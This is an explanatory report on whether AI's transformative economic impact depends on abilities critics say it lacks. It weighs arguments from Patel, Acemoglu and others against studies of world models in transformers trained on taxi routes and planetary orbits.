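# Does transformative economic impact require the abilities critics say AI lacks?

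## What is the claim that a missing ability blocks economic transformation?

Transformative AI usually means AI whose economic effects would rival those of technologies such as electricity or the steam engine. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether current kinds of AI systems could have effects that large. Doubters often argue that these systems lack some human ability, such as understanding cause and effect, and that the economy will not change much until someone builds that ability into them.

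Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Current AI lacks ability X.
2. AI cannot have transformative economic impact without X.
3. X will not arrive soon.

Some critics argue that AI lacks an ability X and will not gain it soon, that transformative economic impact depends on X, and that this impact will therefore not arrive soon either. This report calls X the named deficit and the claim that impact depends on X the necessity premise. The discussion below covers only the necessity premise. Suppose that AI lacks causal reasoning today and still lacks it in 2060. If firms can automate most of their valuable work without causal reasoning, its absence has no bearing on when the economy changes.

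Refuting the necessity premise would not prove the conclusion false, since other things can hold an economy back. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay by a journalist and an AI researcher, discusses social and legal hurdles as well as technical ones. One of its examples is the London Underground, which still employs train drivers although the technology to at least partly replace them has existed for decades. The essay also lists open technical problems, but concedes that AI may not need to solve some or even all of them. It claims that nobody can yet rule them out as obstacles, which is much weaker than the necessity premise.

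### The abilities in question

Critics repeatedly name four abilities they say AI lacks, but they do not always define them. A loosely defined ability is easy to call indispensable, so each needs a fixed meaning.

A world model is an internal representation of how a domain works that stays accurate when circumstances change. For example, a warehouse dispatcher has a world model of her loading yard. When the city closes the road to the north gate, she can work out that trucks will queue at the south gate by ten and that the bakery order should leave first, even though the north gate has never closed before.

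Causal reasoning means working out what would happen if somebody changed something, not only noticing which things usually occur together. A store manager sees that sales jump whenever she runs a promotion, but she has always run promotions just before holidays. To estimate how many sales she would lose without promotions, she has to separate their effect from that of the holidays, and she may not be able to do that from her sales records.

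Grounding is a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for, through perception or action. An insurance adjuster who reads "soft subfloor" in a report connects the phrase to floors she has felt sag underfoot. In a system trained only on text, the phrase connects only to other phrases.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience on the job. For example, a new paralegal learns in her first month that one partner wants every indemnity clause flagged, and in her sixth month she still flags them without having been reminded.

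These abilities overlap. The dispatcher's picture of her yard would be of little use if she couldn't use it to predict what closing a gate would cause, so a good world model includes some causal reasoning. The Gradient's list divides the abilities slightly differently, into causal models, embodiment (having a body that senses and acts, which is close to grounding) and tacit knowledge (what people know but cannot write down). The essay suggests that AI may have to pick up tacit knowledge by doing the work, which would require continual learning.

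### Three levels of impact

"Transformative" is at least as imprecise as any of these words. It covers effects that differ in size by a factor of ten or more, and a large effect might require an ability that a small one does not.

Level 1 is a productivity gain on the scale of the internet. It would show up in labor productivity, or output per hour worked. Chad Syverson, an economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), puts U.S. labor productivity growth at about 1.5% a year through the 2010s and nearly 3% during the computer and internet boom of 1995–2004. Earlier general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy, raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. A rise of that size and length would put AI at level 1. The rise can appear late in the data, because firms spend heavily on retraining and reorganizing before a new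 technology pays off, and standard accounts record that spending as a cost without recording the assets it creates. Syverson and two coauthors found that with other technologies, measured productivity could understate the true figure for well over a decade.

Level 2 is the automation of most cognitive work, meaning the work of managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff. It counts as reached when AI actually performs half of this work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an "extreme" scenario that falls just short of this level, with AI performing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that scenario, economic growth reaches 15% a year, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper attaches no probability to this scenario, and in its "modest" scenario,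 output in 2030 is only 1.6% higher than it would be without AI.

A threshold stated as a share of work needs a date, which the word "today's" provides in that measure, because an economy could otherwise cross it again and again. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out that the share of human tasks that machines can do keeps changing, because people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones. They estimate that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people performed in 1800.

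Level 3 is a lasting acceleration of economic growth. According to The Gradient, trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of steam, electricity, computers and the internet. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) puts the average since 1900 at about 2%, a rate at which income per person doubles in 35 years. If growth in output per person in the leading economy stayed above 3% for a decade or more, that would be a reasonable sign that level 3 had begun.

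Researchers often set a far higher bar, which they call explosive growth. The usual threshold, from Davidson's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. At that pace output doubles in under three years. The figure extends a historical pattern. In the long-run data Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% is the next tenfold step. It isn't directly comparable with the 3% ceiling at the frontier, because world output also grows through rising population and through poorer countries catching up. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in *Asterisk*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu added that the pace must last at least ten years.

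The word "explosive" obscures the wide range of growth rates between 3% and 30%. Syverson notes that some enthusiasts predict productivity gains of 5 to 10% a year, but that no whole economy has yet achieved them. Growth that fast would belong to level 3 if it lasted, though it would not be explosive. Duration matters as much as speed, because a technology can make an economy much richer once and then leave it growing at the old rate. In the research side of Korinek and colleagues' model, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. Their extreme scenario ends in 2030, so its 15% growth could be the start of level 3 or a large one-time jump.

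### How published definitions compare

Karnofsky (2016) did much to popularize the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also written for Open Philanthropy. He defined it by its effect on the world and said explicitly that a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. One of his examples is a system that analyzes scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, though it could be worse than people at nearly everything else.

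Later writers used the same term for other things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected several definitions, including Allan Dafoe's (radical changes in welfare, wealth or power) and Michael Horowitz's, which is based on capability and covers anything between a narrow system and a superintelligent one. They found all of them ambiguous and proposed grades instead. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across Open Philanthropy's own definition misunderstood it. The table compares the main definitions with the three levels. Two of the definitions come from secondhand sources: Ajeya Cotra's from Davidson, her colleague at the time, and the investor Vinod Khosla's from Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

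| Definition | What has to happen | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough version | A transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger | 3 |
| Karnofsky, detailed version (one of three routes) | AI can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of world wages as of 2016 | 2, with much physical work added |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, "transformative" | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life, as with electricity | 1 |
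| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, "radically transformative" | The same, but extreme enough to shift the basic measures of human progress | 3 |
| Cotra | Gross world product grows by about 20 to 30% a year | 3, at the far end |
| Khosla | AI does 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs | 2 |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI will be "transformative". The Gradient expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, but doubts that it will cause accelerating growth. A critic with this view has given up the necessity premise at level 1 and defends it only at level 3. Forecasts vary just as widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, compare the 30% threshold with the economist Daron Acemoglu's expectation that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

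Nearly all the definitions in the table name a result and leave open which abilities produce it. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead specify what a system must be able to do. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Cunningham counts a system as AGI only if it can do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks. He concludes that AGI has not arrived if some bottleneck still requires a person. Any ability needed for even one task is therefore necessary by definition, so no economic evidence is needed to establish it. The same is true, for cognitive work, of the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over whatever a remote employee does. It is not true of Khosla's measure, which leaves a fifth of the tasks in each affected job to people, because those could be exactly the tasks that need the missing ability.

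Defining transformative AI by its results leaves the premise that it requires the missing abilities open to evidence, but doesn't refute it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it plausible that many separate AI services, none close to human-level intelligence, could together perform most economically relevant tasks, but they leave a detailed assessment to others.

### Three senses of "required"

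The remaining ambiguity is in the word "requires". "This work requires an ability" can mean that people could not do the task the way they do it if they lacked the ability (the method sense). It can mean that nobody and nothing could produce the task's result without the ability (the result sense). Or it can mean that the economy's total output could not reach a given level while AI lacked the ability, whatever people did to compensate (the economy sense).

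A bookkeeper's month-end close shows how the first two senses differ. She matches every line on the bank statement to an entry in the company's ledger, records the month's costs that have not been billed yet, investigates whatever does not match, and draws up the accounts. She concludes that an unlabeled payment of $4,150 must be the rent because she knows the landlord raised it in March. She expects the electricity estimate to be low because the workshop stood empty for a week. She could not work this way without a picture of the business in her head, so in the method sense the close requires a world model of the firm.

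The owner, however, is paying for a ledger that agrees with the bank, costs recorded in the right month and an explanation for every unmatched item. Software can match payments by amount, date and payee, estimate the electricity charge from past bills and the meter reading, and send a standard query about anything still unmatched. None of these steps uses a representation of how the firm works. If the resulting accounts are as accurate as hers, the close does not require a world model in the result sense.

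Whether a task needs X in the result sense depends on what counts as finished and how many errors the customer will accept. A ledger can balance and still be wrong. If a clerk books a new boiler as a repair, the debits still equal the credits, but the cost is in the wrong account. Matching rules will be nearly enough if the owner only wants books that balance, but the ability may be needed if she wants books that an auditor would accept after a month with a flood, an insurance claim and a half-finished refit. The example shows only that a task can need X in one sense and not the other. How often that happens in real work is an empirical question.

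The claim can be true in the result sense but false in the economy sense, or the reverse. Suppose the flood month does need somebody who understands the business. The firm can keep one bookkeeper for such cases and let software handle the rest, so the total still rises even though the software never gains the ability. If many firms saved work this way, that might be enough for level 1. It would reach level 2 if it removed more than half of the hours in office work generally. But an ability that very few tasks need can also limit the whole economy's growth if nothing else can replace those tasks. This possibility matters most at level 3.

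## Who says broad competence is indispensable, and why?

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang based their 2023 essay in The Gradient on the idea that a few hard tasks can hold back a whole economy. Their claim, which concerns level 3 alone, is that growth will accelerate only if AI transforms every essential sector and every step of the innovation process. If it transforms only some, they argue, AI will probably resemble earlier inventions.

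Their example is an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. They suggest that if AI makes writing 100 times faster, this economy may only double in size. One way to get this result is to assume that each product initially takes half of all working hours and that people always want the two in the same proportion. Matching the old output would then take 0.5% of the old hours for writing and 50% for building, so a workforce that kept working full hours could produce about twice as much of both. Even if writing took no time, output would no more than double.

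This arithmetic doesn't involve causal reasoning or any other ability. To establish the necessity premise, Ramani and Wang would also have to show that some essential sector cannot change until AI gains a particular ability, and their evidence for this is weaker. For causal models, they cite a simple case in which a system trained to predict sequences goes wrong once it starts to act. For embodiment, they cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who regards thinking and having a body as inseparable. For tacit knowledge, they note that even a very detailed recipe won't let a novice cook a great dish. But this example shows only how people acquire the skill, so it makes tacit knowledge necessary in the method sense, and a machine might produce the dish another way.

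This is presumably why they concede that AI may not need to solve all of these problems. They are more confident about physical work, and think growth is highly unlikely to accelerate greatly unless machines get better at handling the physical world, because housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all depend on such work.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, makes a stronger claim about a single ability, continual learning. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, do not improve with practice as employees do. Patel had spent over 100 hours building LLM tools to tidy automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help him draft essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. Claude 4 Opus, then a new model from the AI company Anthropic, could rewrite a transcript but could not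 learn over the months which edits he liked, so he kept paying a person to do it.

Users can write better instructions, but Patel doubts that this comes close to learning. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Models pick up some of his preferences during a session but lose them when it ends.

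Some people think existing systems would transform the economy far more than the internet did even if all AI progress stopped. Patel disagreed, and estimated in June 2025 that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. His estimate doesn't rule out level 2, because level 2 is defined by the work AI performs and he is counting jobs. He expects AI to take over many tasks inside jobs that survive. If AI took over half the hours in every office job and employers kept everyone on to do something new, no jobs would disappear and the economy would still have reached level 2.

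The 25% figure also assumes that all progress stops, which rules out much more than improvements in continual learning. Separately, Patel says that even with more training data, he expects white-collar work to end up in a similar position unless continual learning improves. This is the necessity premise, and he gives no figure for it.

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, had told Patel the opposite on his podcast. In the passage Patel quotes, Bricken expects AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalls and models never gain general intelligence, because the tasks are worth so much and data on them is easy enough to collect. His forecast contradicts the necessity premise at level 2, but it depends on whether the data that developers can collect includes what a worker in a particular firm has to know.

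Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, disputes that assumption by recounting a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook image-classification problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed why employers value people. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next small task in the same laboratory would need another custom training process, whereas a person can learn all of these tasks from a few comments. He concludes that nobody can automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills.

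Patel's claim that AI needs continual learning is the most sweeping necessity claim in the debate, and it rests on the cost of training. He accepts that a model could learn to spot macrophages on a particular laboratory's slides, but he denies that training it would be worth the money. If custom training became cheap enough, this task would no longer require continual learning, even if models were no better at learning continually than they are now.

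Patel also notes that AI companies buy practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasons that they would not bother if they expected models to learn on the job soon. He may be right about when continual learning will arrive, but the spending counts slightly against his view that the economy needs it, because the companies evidently hope to sell skills that they have built in one at a time.

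His other evidence is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 Patel put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. He rejects slow adoption as an explanation, arguing that firms hire people all the time and could take on a truly humanlike AI even more easily. But when sellers compete hard, customers can pay far less than the work is worth to them, and Patel himself describes the competition as fierce. We also can't tell from revenue which ability is missing.

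He admits that such judgments have been wrong before. If somebody had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he writes, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He expects that by 2030 there will be real progress on continual learning and he will be pointing to something else that AI lacks. He could still be right about which abilities are necessary even though he misjudged which are sufficient, but he makes both judgments by picturing a job and guessing which ability it depends on, and that method has already misled him.

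### Replies to Patel

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agrees that nobody has solved continual learning. But he thinks LLMs stuck near their mid-2025 level would still have a transformational impact. Firms would reorganize work around what the models can do instead of waiting for a model that fits a human job description. He doesn't say how large an impact he means, and notes that "transformational" has no agreed definition.

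Mowshowitz also thinks Patel gave up on his tools too early. If four paragraphs of Patel's prose are enough to make a model useful, a stored collection of such examples could be loaded at the start of every session. Employers spend years training people, and a doctor in the United States needs about eight years of medical school and residency after college. Few firms put comparable effort into adapting an AI system, which is sensible while better models keep arriving. If progress stalled, as in Patel's thought experiment, that effort would be more worthwhile. Patel's 25% figure may therefore be too low even on Patel's own assumptions, though Mowshowitz doesn't offer an alternative.

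Neither Patel nor Mowshowitz has measured anything. Patel generalizes from one podcast, where the work is largely satisfying one person's taste, and Mowshowitz replies that most white-collar hours go to much less bespoke work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, shares Patel's doubt that AI could automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress, but disputes the reason for it. He thinks some fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow task) and a little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, would probably fix models' trouble with the podcast tasks. Nobody had yet packaged this as an easy feature. In software engineering, he saw other limits in mid-2025: models were usually poor at acting on their own or got confused.

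Greenblatt describes the learning gap between AI and people as a matter of degree. Current models learn less from each example and are worse at judging whether they have done well. Developers can partly make up for this by using far more data, and by training a model once and running many copies of it. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best human learners. So people can agree that today's systems fall short but disagree about whether they need continual learning.

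### "Something close to AGI"

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, applies the premise to general intelligence as a whole. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that really big productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". He did not say how big. The claim is close to true by definition if he means automating nearly everything, but it needs evidence if he means level 1 or even half of cognitive work.

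His own forecast is well below level 1. He expects firms to automate about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1 to 1.5% in total. At level 1, the gain would be about that large every year.

Acemoglu wrote in a July 2026 essay that automating whole jobs takes a reliability and generality that AI is still far from reaching. The essay appeared in Microsoft AI's magazine *The Humanist Review of AI* and is cited here from a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He had illustrated the need for generality two months earlier with the example of X-ray technicians. Software that processes the images does not replace them, according to Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026), because they also collect patient histories, organize records and coordinate with colleagues.

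Missing abilities account for only part of the 5%. As Inc. Russia explains the calculation, Acemoglu assumes that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of work in the American economy. He then assumes, from the history of electricity and computers, that firms will automate a quarter of that within ten years:

20% × 25% = 5%.

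The limit on what AI can do reduces the share of work it automates from 100% to 20%, and slow adoption reduces it further to 5%. If firms adopted the same systems everywhere, they would automate four times as much work without AI gaining any new ability. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that Acemoglu calls his 5% estimate "no more than a guesstimate".

The AGI requirement also applies only to automation. Acemoglu thinks AI could instead raise productivity by helping workers do things they could not do before. His example is a tool that identifies which material a class has failed to grasp and suggests how the teacher could group the pupils. His research team is building prototypes, and he says a medium-sized language model is enough for them. He therefore claims that general intelligence is necessary for huge gains from replacing people, but leaves open how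 much AI without it could add by assisting them.

### Doubts about intelligence

A critic can deny that AI is intelligent without taking a position on whether economic tasks, such as processing invoices, require intelligence. Acemoglu does this in a public exchange with the economist Joshua Gans, collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Acemoglu opens by asking whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He thinks the answer affects which dangers to watch and which policies to adopt. He describes intelligence as general-purpose, holistic and usually well adapted to its environment, and objects to equating it with pursuing goals autonomously, since plants and insects also do that. He grants that current models have impressive capabilities.

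Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, are probably the best-known critics who say language models lack adequate world models. They argue mainly about what a machine needs for robust or human-level intelligence. Their argument supports the necessity premise only if most valuable work needs that kind of intelligence. People who cite them as authorities on AI's economic limits often leave out this further claim.

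The AI researcher François Chollet regards efficiency as central to intelligence. The Gradient quotes his warning that with unlimited built-in knowledge or experience, developers can produce systems with "little-to-no generalization power". That is a reason not to call such a system intelligent, but it could still be useful. A model that has seen a million insurance claims may process the next one correctly, however inefficiently it learned. Its economic impact would then depend on how often work departs from what developers have prepared it for, and Chollet's remark does not settle how often that happens.

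### Four grounds and what would refute them

These positions rest on four reasons for thinking that AI needs abilities it lacks: it would have to handle rare situations, learn context on the job as people do, work reliably, and do physical work. Only systems that still lack one of these abilities can provide evidence that it is unnecessary. If AI gained continual learning next year and then automated most office work, that would be consistent with Patel's claim that continual learning is necessary, and he could fairly say that he had predicted it.

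People usually argue for world models and causal reasoning by pointing to rare situations. Ramani and Wang note that radiology job postings hit a record in 2021, despite a famous prediction that AI would replace radiologists. They also cite a review of 31 industry predictions about self-driving cars made since 1960. All 27 whose dates had passed were wrong. They blame a long tail of tasks that are absent from the training data, hard to put into words or too risky to hand over. Only the tasks absent from the data clearly call for a world model. The failed predictions show that insiders underestimated the difficulty, but not which of these causes was responsible.

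A good test would be to give a system that has been shown to fail at causal reasoning every case that reaches an office over a year or more, including the unusual ones. If it did as well as experienced staff, the office's work would not need causal reasoning in the result sense. If it failed only on unusual cases that a few people could handle cheaply, the work would need causal reasoning in the result sense but perhaps not in the economy sense.

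In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss a related but different view. Narayanan says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of this learning has to happen inside real organizations doing real tasks, which slows progress. He would change his mind if skills learned in games carried over well to open-ended tasks. That result would undermine his case for a speed limit, but not the premise that broad competence is necessary, because it would show AI gaining a general ability rather than managing without one. Narayanan still expects AI to transform the economy, gradually and over decades.

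The definition of context learned on the job could shift after the results are in. Suppose a firm gives an unchanging model a growing file of notes about its clients, and after six months the model serves them as well as an employee hired on the same day. A defender of the premise could reply that the notes are a form of continual learning. Patel can't make that reply, because his saxophone example is meant to show that notes are no substitute for it. The result would therefore refute him, as would cheap custom training for each laboratory's slides. For level 2, however, the substitutes would have to work across most office occupations, so evidence from one kind of firm would not be enough.

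Acemoglu speaks about reliability from experience. He has used Dragon dictation software since 1997, when he developed trouble with his hands. Version 16 had a claimed accuracy of 99%, but according to Inc. Russia he finds that the remaining 1% changes the meaning of sentences, so he has to reread every letter. At that accuracy, a 300-word letter would contain about three wrong words, and he can't know in advance where they are. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, concluded from the essay that even 99% accuracy is not enough for full automation. Yet Acemoglu kept using the software, since a tool too unreliable to replace a typist can still save a lot of typing.

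Tasks demand more reliability when mistakes do more damage. Narayanan finds AI tools that compile research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a flawed report does less damage than a wrong purchase. Cotra asked him to imagine an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, but only slowly and expensively because it checked everything three times. He said this would be "super convincing", but that he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could achieve it. If more computing power did achieve it, reliability would no longer be a reason to wait for a new ability. Nor would it be a reason if people or other software could catch the errors for less money than the automation saves.

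Physical work matters mainly at level 3, because housing, energy, transport and healthcare together make up over a third of American GDP, according to Ramani and Wang. Business Today reports that Acemoglu expects manufacturing and construction to take longer to automate, because robotics is limited and AI has a weak grasp of spatial and causal relationships. Patel concludes that hardware is not the main obstacle, because people need very little training to steer existing robots through useful work by remote control. He emphasizes learning instead, because without a humanlike learner, developers have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

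Robots trained laboriously, one task at a time, could refute the claim that physical work needs humanlike learning or grounding if they came to do most building, transport and care work at a reasonable cost. Faster growth without capable robots would refute the broader claim that level 3 depends on automating physical work at all. But the faster growth would have to last about a decade before anyone could be confident of it. Until then, the argument at level 3 relies mostly on growth models.

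## Can a machine get the right result without understanding the task?

People do most of their work by understanding it, but a machine may get the same result another way. It can rely on past cases if it has so many that a new case nearly always resembles an old one. It can also search, trying a huge number of possibilities and keeping the best, or use statistical regularities for as long as the conditions behind them stay the same. For example, a bakery that has sold 80 rolls every Monday for three years can bake 80 next Monday without knowing who eats them, but it will bake too many if many of the rolls went to a nearby school that has since closed.

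Whether these substitutes are good enough is a question about single tasks, and answering it doesn't settle any of the three levels of impact.

### Chess, translation and proteins

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat every human player would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without general intelligence. It could only play chess, which it did by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Chess programs still went on misjudging "fortresses", positions in which one side is far ahead in pieces but can never break through. However many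 moves ahead a program searches, the extra pieces are still there, so it rates the position as nearly won.

Chess is evidence that a machine can perform a hard task without general intelligence, but poor evidence that it can do so without a world model, because Deep Blue's programmers gave it the complete rules of the game, which never change.

Translation is a better test. The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that machines could not produce high-quality translations unaided. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", about a boy who has been looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel saw no way to supply a machine with all such facts. Around 1990, IBM researchers tried a method that mostly did without such facts. They had a computer estimate which English and French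 words and phrases usually correspond, using the proceedings of Canada's parliament, which exist in both languages. In 2006, Google launched a translation service based on the same idea. In 2016, shortly before switching the service to neural networks, Google said it was translating more than 100 billion words a day.

The translations were good enough for reading a foreign web page but too unreliable for signing a contract. For example, Turkish uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", and the service tended to translate it as "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses, regardless of the person's gender.

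A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, determined largely by the order of the amino acids. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted these shapes with close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements for most of the proteins in the field's main competition. It did this without simulating folding, although many researchers had expected that a program would have to calculate the forces between thousands of atoms as the chain folds. DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 known structures. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded shape. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives, often returns a single shape for a protein that switches between several, and gives little information about how the chain folds or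 what one mutation will change.

In translation and protein prediction, machines did a large share of the work without the knowledge that was supposed to be indispensable, though that knowledge still mattered for the rest. But these successes were picked in hindsight. Other tasks have proved much harder than insiders expected, as the failed forecasts about self-driving cars that The Gradient cites show.

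### Taxi routes without a map

It is hard to check whether a language model has a world model of tax law, because nobody can write down the true one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore chose a small world with known rules, the streets of Manhattan. They used data on real taxi rides to generate routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind LLMs, to predict the next direction without giving them the map. One learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and one from routes that wandered at random.

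On trips that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time.

Scores like these can mean very little, as Vafa and colleagues explain with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it doesn't track the board.

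So the researchers tested the taxi networks more strictly. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. A correct map would score 1 on this test, but the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the second network's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. Stray errors could not account for this, because when the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

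Then they introduced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn and let the network continue from there. The table shows the share of rides that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% or more |
| 10% | 8% | 99% or more |
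| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 symbols, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of rides. About that many failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin a ride. The network trained on random routes did far better, presumably because its training data already included taxis in many unusual places.

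Language models of the time could similarly get correct results without being consistent. GPT-4 solved all of the researchers' three-person seating puzzles, but it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it accepted the same further statements when given equivalent sets of clues.

### A second look at the taxi networks

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random routes and disagreed with the original diagnosis. They could read the taxi's position from that activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network took the correct turn for the new location in more than half of the trials. So this network did contain a faithful map and used it to choose its turns.

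The network's mistakes came from errors in tracking its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the code for a wrong intersection can become stronger than the right one. The signal dropped sharply when a ride had lasted at least 60 moves and the destination was at least 20 moves away. Such situations made up 0.1% of all situations in normal rides, but 5.4% in the test that had produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

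This finding is evidence of a world model only in the network trained on random routes. In the one trained on shortest routes, just 12.7% of intersections passed the same reading test. That network represented the direction of the destination, but not much of the map. It is the clearest example for both sides of the argument, because it was almost perfect on ordinary rides without a good world model but broke down as soon as something unexpected happened.

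The network trained on random routes shows that a system can have a world model and still be unreliable, so its failures do not prove that it lacks one. Somebody deciding whether to use such a system would probably learn more by asking how closely the working conditions match the training data than by asking whether it has a world model.

Better design can also reduce the weakness. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), deeper networks did substantially better on the taxi task, while wider ones hardly improved. In a test by Beckmann and colleagues, a deep, narrow network of this kind completed 77.5% of rides with frequent detours, compared with 63.1% for the far larger original.

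### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network trained to make Kepler's predictions would also learn Newton's explanation.

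They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it had never encountered, its predictions were almost exact, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect). Next they trained the same network a little further, on examples of the gravitational force acting on a planet, and had it predict the force elsewhere. Newton's law says that

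F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A network that had worked out this law should have needed few examples.

The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers gave its predictions for five different samples of solar systems to software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The software found a different formula for each sample, and all five were nonsense. One depended on the mass of a single body and not on distance. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

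They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three LLMs that were current in 2025. Each model received a planet's trajectory with 10 of 450 force values filled in and had to supply the rest. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training text. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the models had to recognize that the law applied, which is often the hard part of real work too. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

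The orbit network remained just as good at predicting where a planet will be, the task it was trained for. It failed when the researchers switched the task to working out what force acts on the planet. An astronomer who only needs to know where to point a telescope could still use its predictions.

The same study found a similar result for the board game Othello. When a trained network reconstructed the board from a list of moves, it often misplaced some pieces but still got the set of legal next moves right. Training had rewarded it for predicting moves, and it had learned enough about the board to do that.

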